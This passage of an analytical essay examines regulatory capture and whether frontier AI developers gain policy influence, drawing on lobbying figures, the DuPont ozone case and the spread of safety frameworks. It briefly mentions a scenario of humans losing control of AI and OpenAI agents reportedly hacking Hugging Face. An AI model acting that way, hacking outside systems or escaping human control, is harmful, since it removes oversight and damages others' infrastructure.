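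The odds deserve little weight. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* says they come mostly from gut feeling, and they assume, among other things, that the United States and China both join the ban or that other countries can deter whoever stays out. Critics also question whether ignorance is the obstacle. One commenter on the plan objected on the basis of "mistake vs conflict theory", the question of whether people disagree because some are misinformed or because their interests differ. Another critic, replying to Alfour, argued that information may be enough to get a lawmaker to sign a vague statement, but not to pass a law that stops people from making a lot of money. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake, so ControlAI should expect well-funded opponents if it gets close to a ban.

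Comparing budgets can mislead as well. Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals would fund ControlAI at $50 million a year for 10,000 years, but investors who expect a profit would never have given that money to a campaign group. Realistically, advocacy could have had only the founders' and employees' time and whatever early funding came from people who cared more about safety than returns. Building can also produce money for advocacy later. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but counts commercial success in its favor, as "extremely useful for policy influence".

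People are easier to redirect than capital, but hiring them is expensive. ControlAI says that even with $500 million a year it probably couldn't match what AI companies pay their lobbyists. Its supporters also disagree with other outsiders about where people should work. Alfour thinks that evaluators and cautious think tanks draw talent away from plain advocacy, just as company safety teams do. By his standard, founding another METR instead of Anthropic would also have been a mistake.

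The writer Scott Alexander has defended the people who stay at AI companies. He supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks survival will depend largely on whether the companies take safety seriously, and that telling every worried employee to quit would make this less likely. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Even if Alexander is right, his argument is about how companies build AI and doesn't require them to have any influence in Washington. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander sees educating politicians as part of the work toward a global pause, and people can educate politicians without training a model.

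## The case that developers bend the rules they help write

A developer that gains influence over AI policy might use it to steer regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's, which economists call regulatory capture. This is a bigger problem for the seat-at-the-table argument than the existence of good outside experts, because experts who can persuade a senator just as well only make the developer's seat unnecessary, while a developer that uses its seat to bend the law does harm.

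Critics accuse AI developers of bending the rules they help write, but in opposite directions. David Sacks, supporters of open-weight models and some smaller companies say developers want safety rules in order to shut out rivals. Safety advocates such as Mikhail Samin say developers ask for strict rules in public and then work to weaken them.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments, unlike companies, can force people to do things, so an industry can profit by getting the government to subsidize it, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its product or keep out new competitors. Stigler thought that every industry with enough political power would try to keep out competitors. His examples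 included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since Congress created the board in 1938.

Stigler also looked at how states regulated trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road in both cases. But when he compared weight limits across all the states, he found they were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better, so the railroads got only part of what they wanted.

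Another economist, Bruce Yandle, described in 1983 how a selfish interest and a moral one can support the same rule. He called this "bootleggers and Baptists", after Sunday bans on liquor sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. The two groups didn't have to cooperate, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. In AI, the Baptists could be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger could be a large developer that can easily afford safety tests. Anthropic is unusual because its critics cast it as both. However, a developer's profit from a safety rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

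Capture can also happen without any plan. An official who knows little about AI and spends her week with people from AI companies may start to see the subject as they do. She may admire them, have friends among them, or have nobody else to ask. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt. It also warns that industries AI threatens, such as law, health care and the media, have their own reasons to influence an AI regulator.

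### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. But almost every law benefits somebody, so this method nearly always finds someone to blame. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause much of it.

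One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the commission regulating railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

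Their test is very hard to pass, so an accusation that fails it may still be true. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that they admit, in a footnote, that probably no case meets the test without controversy.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off with none. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say that most regulation is probably weakly captured and that they suspect strong capture is much rarer. This is reassuring about regulation, but less so about the seat-at-the-table argument. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, made a testing law more likely to pass but weakened it so much that its expected benefit fell slightly. The law was still worth having, so the capture was weak, but the world would have been safer without Larkfield.

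### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how the industry influences AI policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the US, Britain and the EU. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. The six that came up most often were:

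| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, meet them and testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom officials may consult | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to tell officials and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from their executives' prestige and expertise | 7 |
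| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |

Four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important, and none mentioned private threats. These counts measure what experts noticed, which may differ from what changed policy.

As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China. They also worried about companies publishing their own safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because lawmakers might treat those policies as the starting point for a law. Amodei calls nearly the same process a "race to the top". Wei and colleagues accept that this process isn't always harmful. The harm depends on whether lawmakers would otherwise have started from something stricter.

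Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors. One of the three thought developers weren't trying to do this yet because their products weren't commercially successful. That was a fair point in early 2024 but is out of date now. Another said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

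Newer work also emphasizes attempts to avoid regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they count as capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were shaping public debate and getting around existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. Among the most frequent justifications was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency. By Carpenter and Moss's test, though, showing that a company pushed for a policy is only part of proving capture, because the policy also has to change. Both studies fit Samin's charge better than Sacks's.

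### The charge that safety rules shut out rivals

Sacks made his accusation on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark replied that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

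Safety rules can hurt small companies more than large ones, even when they are good rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies in the United States have to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the cost much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close.

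The exemption for startups that Amodei cited in reply to Sacks is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic backed SB 53 to crush them. But the exemption doesn't cover companies just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. If AI safety rules are keeping any companies out of the market, they are probably medium-sized developers.

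The exemption fits Stigler's observation that small firms often do better in politics than in the market, because politicians care about them too. When the US government gave refiners quotas to import oil in 1959, the smallest got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest got 3.8%.

Revenue thresholds do little for open-weight developers, some of which are very large. If a law required companies to withdraw any model found to be dangerous, Anthropic could switch its model off, but Meta could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The law would hurt Meta more, which would benefit Anthropic. But if open models are more dangerous because nobody can recall them, treating them more strictly may be in the public interest. Proving capture here would require first settling whether open models are more dangerous.

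Sacks's case would be much stronger if internal documents showed that Anthropic had chosen a requirement because its rivals couldn't meet it, or if the company had lobbied to remove the exemptions. The closest public evidence is Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress, which set a computing threshold a tenth of SB 53's and covered companies that spend heavily on AI research even if they earn little. It would therefore apply to a few richly funded newcomers that escape SB 53's heaviest duties, but not to ordinary startups.

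The proposal would also bind Anthropic, which is a good reply to Sacks but not a conclusive one. A rule that costs a company money can still give it an advantage if the rule costs its competitors more.

The accusers have financial interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capital firms make money when startups grow without expensive regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among others.

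### The charge that developers weaken the rules

In late 2025, Samin contrasted what Anthropic had said about regulation with what it had asked legislators to do. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and that models should have to pass them before release. A year later, California was considering SB 1047, the broad bill that Newsom later vetoed. It would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. Anthropic asked legislators to remove this power and to hold companies responsible only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It also opposed a new state agency to enforce safety standards.

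Samin thinks this makes no sense for a company that takes catastrophe seriously, since the police can stop a reckless driver before he hits anyone. By Samin's count, Anthropic requested nine changes to the bill and got five in full and three in part, but it never formally supported the amended bill.

Anthropic's explanation was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. It had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own safety policy to a product, and it feared that the state would write immature methods into law. This may well have been true, but a legislator has to take such a claim on trust, because only the company knows how its policy worked in practice.

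Anthropic co-founder Clark warned that the fines in New York's RAISE Act were a real risk to smaller companies. Samin calls this false, because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models. Months after Clark's warning, Sacks accused Anthropic itself of harming startups.

Samin also alleges that Anthropic lobbied privately against mandatory safety policies in Europe, but he relies on unnamed sources. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) suggests that AI companies in general oppose regulation even more in private than in public, but this is an informed guess because its evidence is all public. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that suggest the same.

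To prove the charge, Samin would need an early draft of a law, a request from the developer to weaken it, a weaker final version and some evidence that legislators would otherwise have kept the original text. He has Anthropic's request to weaken SB 1047 and the changes to the bill, but it never became law, so no weakened law resulted. Some of his criticism is also out of date. He complained that Amodei opposed any regulation beyond transparency, but in 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. The draft bill that leaked that autumn has given Samin's side new reasons for suspicion.

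Sacks and Samin could both be right about the same law. If every developer had to produce a long annual report that cost millions and caught nothing, the requirement would burden smaller rivals without making anyone safer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law that copies what they already do. The large companies would avoid spending more on compliance, while their competitors would have to catch up.

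### Who else officials can ask

Developers can answer both charges by saying that officials need their help, even if it comes with some bias. Reiss (2014) argues that "capture" is an unhelpful word for a close relationship between industry and regulator, because it makes the relationship look bad from the start and hides its benefits. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies for it, and that those companies have their own interests.

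The former staffer gave Wei and colleagues an example from a congressional hearing on cryptocurrency. An exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they gave Congress a mixture of "genuinely helpful information" and things that suited the company. The staffer could tell that it was a mixture, but an office without any experts might not be able to.

It is less clear that industry is the only source of the information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for advice about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the rate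 of business comments. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that companies use public comments alone to gain an information advantage.

These results count against the idea that officials would have no technical evidence without companies. But anyone can look up a published article, while a frontier developer's special knowledge is mostly unpublished and may be shared in meetings rather than in public comments. Also, many of the businesses in the study don't build frontier AI.

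A comment also doesn't necessarily change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they made no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love explains as a way for agencies to protect themselves in case someone sued.

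Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from industry. Officials could then check what developers told them. A developer's seat at the table would also be less valuable, because officials would depend on the developer less.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

A producer's support can also help bring about a strong rule. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed this for years, though it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, but largely gave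 up when new regulation began to look unlikely.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In 1986 DuPont, the biggest American producer of CFCs, came out in support of international limits on them, so American negotiators could now push for a strong treaty without having to fight the company. In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which went further than DuPont had asked by requiring developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later strengthened the treaty into a ban.

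DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and some European officials suspected, perhaps correctly, that this was why it supported a treaty restricting CFCs. But environmentalists wanted a treaty too, and they were right about the danger. The treaty moved policy toward the public interest, so it wasn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition.

Several conditions made this possible. The evidence came from scientists outside the company, so DuPont couldn't control what governments knew. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could replace them with more expensive products. American companies also feared that Congress or the courts would restrict only them, while a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors. The treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join, and governments could measure compliance by counting tons of a chemical.

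AI developers have the same reason as DuPont to want rules that bind their competitors, but the other conditions are weaker or missing. Much of the evidence about dangerous models comes from the companies that make them, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger. A company such as Anthropic also has no substitute for frontier AI. It can support mandatory testing and still sell its models if they pass, but a ban on building more capable ones would threaten its whole business. DuPont's example therefore gives more reason to expect developers to help with testing laws than with a halt.

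DuPont had also been making CFCs for decades before anyone suspected they were harmful. It didn't enter the business to influence a treaty, and the negotiators needed only the support of an existing producer.

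## Whether influence comes from models, money or expertise

Officials might listen to a frontier developer because of its models, its money or its staff's expertise. Someone who wants to be heard would need to build frontier AI only if the influence came from the models. A rich donor can pay lobbyists without training a model, and an engineer can resign and take her knowledge with her.

Models, money and expertise are hard to separate because they usually come together. Anthropic pays its lobbyists with revenue from its models, which also attract the researchers whom officials want to question. The most useful cases are therefore companies and people with only one of the three.

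### How close to the frontier a developer must be

In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't the leader, though not "quite as powerfully". The two statements are compatible, because several companies can be at the frontier while only one leads, but the footnote weakens the case for trying to be first.

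Calvin attributed to Anthropic, without naming the speaker, the much stronger claim that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic did nothing for safety in the years when OpenAI was ahead of it.

In his response to the November essay, Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can race to the top from second or joint first place. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up everyone's progress. This gives a developer a reason to stay slightly behind the leaders, though a company that does so may not be able to stay close. In a pitch to investors that leaked in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a piece about Anthropic's strategy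 and ethics, relays critics' charge that the company's leaders had instead repeatedly led early investors and staff to expect only "second-best" models.

Amodei was writing about influence on rivals. With governments, how close a developer must be to the frontier probably depends on what it offers them. A company can explain how a testing rule would work if its own models go through similar tests, and last year's models would often be enough for that. To break the industry's united opposition to a bill, legislators must recognize the company as a major developer. A company needs the most capable model only to warn about a danger that has not appeared in any other model.

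Anthropic's early history suggests that a developer can get a hearing while it is small and not in the lead. In July 2023 it was a startup that had just opened its model to the general public for the first time, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. It had no federal lobbyists until the following March. Amodei still testified to the Senate that July, and he asked for tests, audits and more money for research on measuring AI, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts. But the other two witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were professors who did not build frontier models, so building one was not a requirement for testifying.

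By 2026 Anthropic had far more access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The company was also writing its own federal bill. On 15 September its co-founder Tom Brown spoke with the commerce secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Later that month Trump invited Amodei to a private dinner, which CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) covered. Amodei also met John Thune, the Senate majority leader, for 20 to 25 minutes.

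It is much less clear that he changed their minds. When he called for regulation on 12 September, Trump dismissed the risks as "a hoax". The Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, said after Brown's call that its stance on the company had not changed. Anthropic also got some of its access because it had clashed with the Commerce Department over the security of its Mythos and Fable models. Officials would call any company whose models worried them, whether or not it cared about safety.

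### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby the US federal government have to report what they spend each quarter. The totals for the main developers and Nvidia are:

| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | about $19 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | $9.4 million by June |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $4.7 million |
| Anthropic | less than $3.6 million | $5.6 million |
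| OpenAI | at most $4 million | $3.8 million |

The 2025 figures for Meta, Google and Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The 2026 figures are sums of quarterly figures from Tech Oversight (2026), Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The upper limit for Anthropic in 2025 follows from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The upper limit for OpenAI follows from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which reports that 2026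 was the first year in which OpenAI spent more than $1 million in a quarter.

The figures are rough. Infobae puts Nvidia's spending at about $6 million in each period, and Digi.no puts Google's spending in the first half of 2026 at only about $6.5 million. Companies also report under different definitions. Nvidia uses one in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law.

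If lobbying money determined influence over AI policy, Meta would have the most and Anthropic would have had almost none until recently. But much of Meta's money goes to subjects other than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes and privacy among the issues that the largest companies lobby on. Anthropic's spending isn't all on safety. Its latest filing covers export controls, but also a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity, and Mother Jones (2026) found that it had spent at least $90,000 in California promoting data center development. Disclosures don't show how much of the total went to making AI safer.

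Companies can spend far more on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with them. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, the second in late July 2026. A rival group, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI regulation. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

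The $40 million is the best evidence that building frontier AI gives a company money to spend on politics. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about five hours, yet the sum is close to the $50 million that ControlAI says it needs for a year. Few campaign groups could match it. But other technology companies have money too. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the largest of them, counts more than $190 million in industry donations to super PACs for the midterms.

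The clearest contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law, ran for Congress. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him, including $3 million from Public First Action, while Leading the Future attacked him. He lost by four percentage points to Micah Lasher, another state legislator (Mowshowitz, *AI #174*). His loss shows that $10 million can't guarantee a seat even for a strong candidate. It's unclear whether the attacks caused his defeat, since voters had other reasons to prefer Lasher and nobody knows how Bores would have done if both sides had stayed out.

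On the other side, Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million, according to the reporter Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his article on Anthropic's draft bill. Mowshowitz read the withdrawal as a sign that power was shifting toward supporters of regulation. Public First Action was holding back too. By September it had kept most of its money and spent only about $100,000 on an ad for Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who favors government oversight of AI.

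The Democrats' victories in November are weak evidence of what the AI money achieved, because both super PACs support candidates from both parties. Measuring the money's effect on election results would require comparing the races the super PACs entered with similar races they ignored. Even that comparison would miss any influence on legislators who vote differently because they fear what a super PAC might spend against them.

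### Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz

Neither Nvidia, which sells chips, nor the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz leads in frontier models. Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago. Yet Issue One places Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, inside the Trump administration's policymaking apparatus, along with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

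The seating at the White House lunch in September is a small example of the same pattern. According to Mowshowitz in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg sat near Trump, while Amodei and Brown sat much further away. OpenAI's Brockman wasn't especially central. The heads of a chipmaker and two trailing developers therefore sat closer to the president than the representatives of the two companies then leading in AI. Mowshowitz warns against reading too much into a seating chart, and Anthropic did get two places.

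Officials need Nvidia because the United States wants to stay ahead in AI and American companies depend on its chips. The company is also worth about $6 trillion. The White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China after Nvidia's lobbying budget had grown sevenfold in a year, but the budget may have had little to do with the reversal, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have got a meeting with the president without it.

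Andreessen Horowitz has neither chips nor models, but it has money and an outlook close to the administration's. Trump wants fast development and few rules, so he may invite people who already agree with him. If so, they have a lot of access but could have little influence, because he would have made many of the same decisions without them. If access depends on agreement, that would also explain why Anthropic had so much more trouble in Washington than Meta, despite having better models.

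These two cases show that a company can be heard on AI without leading in frontier models. They don't show that someone who wants stricter rules could do the same, because Andreessen Horowitz has mostly asked for what the administration already favored. A group of researchers worried about AI also couldn't have set up another Nvidia instead of Anthropic.

### Current and former employees as witnesses

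Staff who leave an AI company can take their knowledge of frontier AI with them. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he resigned because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, people lose control of them. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a *New York Times* interviewer that he had read it.

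The vice president read AI 2027 in 2025, even though Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had neither an AI model nor a large lobbying budget. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI surely helped, as did the large readership his co-author Scott Alexander already had. But getting the vice president to read a paper isn't the same as influencing policy, and the administration went on to fight state AI laws that same year.

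Jacob Coxon had a more visible effect. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause. The Straits Times credits his departure with bringing fears about AI into the mainstream, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it prepared people to listen to Amodei's essay a few days later. But OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, so the public already had reasons to worry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), companies also used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders just before selling shares to the public.

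Former employees don't all warn about the same dangers. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the same article that discussion had turned back to existential risk and away from present dangers, such as military AI that people already use to kill.

Employees can also speak out without leaving. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. More than half worked outside Anthropic, so people willing to sign such a statement don't work only at a safety-motivated developer. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so it is hard to treat the statement as independent of management. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. Their reasons may have varied, but this fits Hinton's observation that people censor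 themselves while they work for a company.

Former employees have two disadvantages as advisers. Their knowledge goes out of date, so someone who left OpenAI in 2024 can't describe from experience how it trains models now. They can also resign only once, while a company can go back to the same senator every month. Companies can also hire experts from government, as OpenAI did in June when Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined to work on policy.

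### Whom the public and officials trust

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, slightly more than had such confidence in technology companies. The survey predates Anthropic, and the question was about building AI, not giving advice on it. A more recent Quinnipiac University poll found that more than seven in ten voters prefer candidates who back stricter AI guardrails (Eastland 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Voters who want guardrails might still believe a company that asks for them, so this poll is a better measure of distrust of the technology than of distrust of its makers.

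Officials don't automatically trust people outside the companies either. Eastland writes that Trump administration officials were skeptical of the groups best suited to evaluate AI models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slower AI development. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative complains that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

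An evaluator with nothing to sell can therefore still look partisan to the officials it needs to persuade. But officials' attitudes can change quickly. Trump endorsed outside auditors on 29 September, about two weeks after calling the risks a hoax. Amodei had dined with him in the meantime, but Eastland attributes the shift to the coming elections, in which Trump's enthusiasm for unrestricted AI put him at odds with skeptical voters.

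## Whether developers' safety practices become law

In Amodei's race to the top, rival developers are supposed to copy a safer practice and lawmakers then make it compulsory. The frontier safety framework is a good test case because it has been through both steps. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to have one.

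### METR's idea and Anthropic's first policy

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Anthropic credited METR with originating it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains how such a policy should work. A developer states which dangerous capabilities its current safeguards can handle and tests its models for them. If a model exceeds those limits and the developer can't improve its safeguards quickly, the developer stops making more capable models until it can.

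If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to prevent users from getting that help, or else not release the model. It would also have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could remove the safeguards. If its security wasn't good enough to prevent theft, it would not develop further models with such abilities.

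METR saw voluntary promises as practice for later laws, which could borrow methods that companies had already tried. It did not expect the promises to be enough, and it thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It promised to test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective computing power (which counts better training methods as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.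 It could loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

### How the framework spread to rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic had. OpenAI graded each kind of risk from low to critical and said it would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all had frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

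Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt policies of their own, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. The timing is consistent with this, but others were pushing developers in the same direction. METR had been consulting several parties about the idea, and the British government was asking companies for much the same thing in 2023. Anthropic wrote that its first policy drew on government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Many of the later frameworks fulfilled promises from the Seoul summit. OpenAI's policy came out only three months after Anthropic's, so OpenAI may already have been working on it when Anthropic's was published.

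Anthropic probably made safety frameworks spread sooner, and it gave other developers a worked example. METR couldn't have provided that example alone, because it had no frontier model to apply a policy to. But the example could have come from a company that wasn't founded for safety. If OpenAI had gone first, governments would still have had a framework to study.

A race to the top can also spread escape clauses that weaken safety policies. In October 2024 Anthropic widened its emergency exception, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025.

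### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had to spell out how. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, the professor who had testified alongside Amodei in 2023. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025. Besides the general rounds of comment, developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs.

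Those workshops gave developers access, but whether developers also had influence depends on which clauses the chairs would have written differently without their input. If Samin's unproven allegation about Anthropic's lobbying in Europe is right, the company resisted turning its own practice into law, though it signed the finished code.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it as well. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most serious risks. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta already had a safety framework, so a company can accept a practice while it is voluntary and still object when officials write it down. Meta must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

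The safety chapter closely resembles the companies' frameworks. METR (2025) wrote a template that any developer could use, taking most of the content from the chapter and the rest from its survey of company policies. Signatories set tiers of risk, estimate when their models will reach the higher ones and plan safeguards. They also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is fairly close to Anthropic's promise to pause, except that each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

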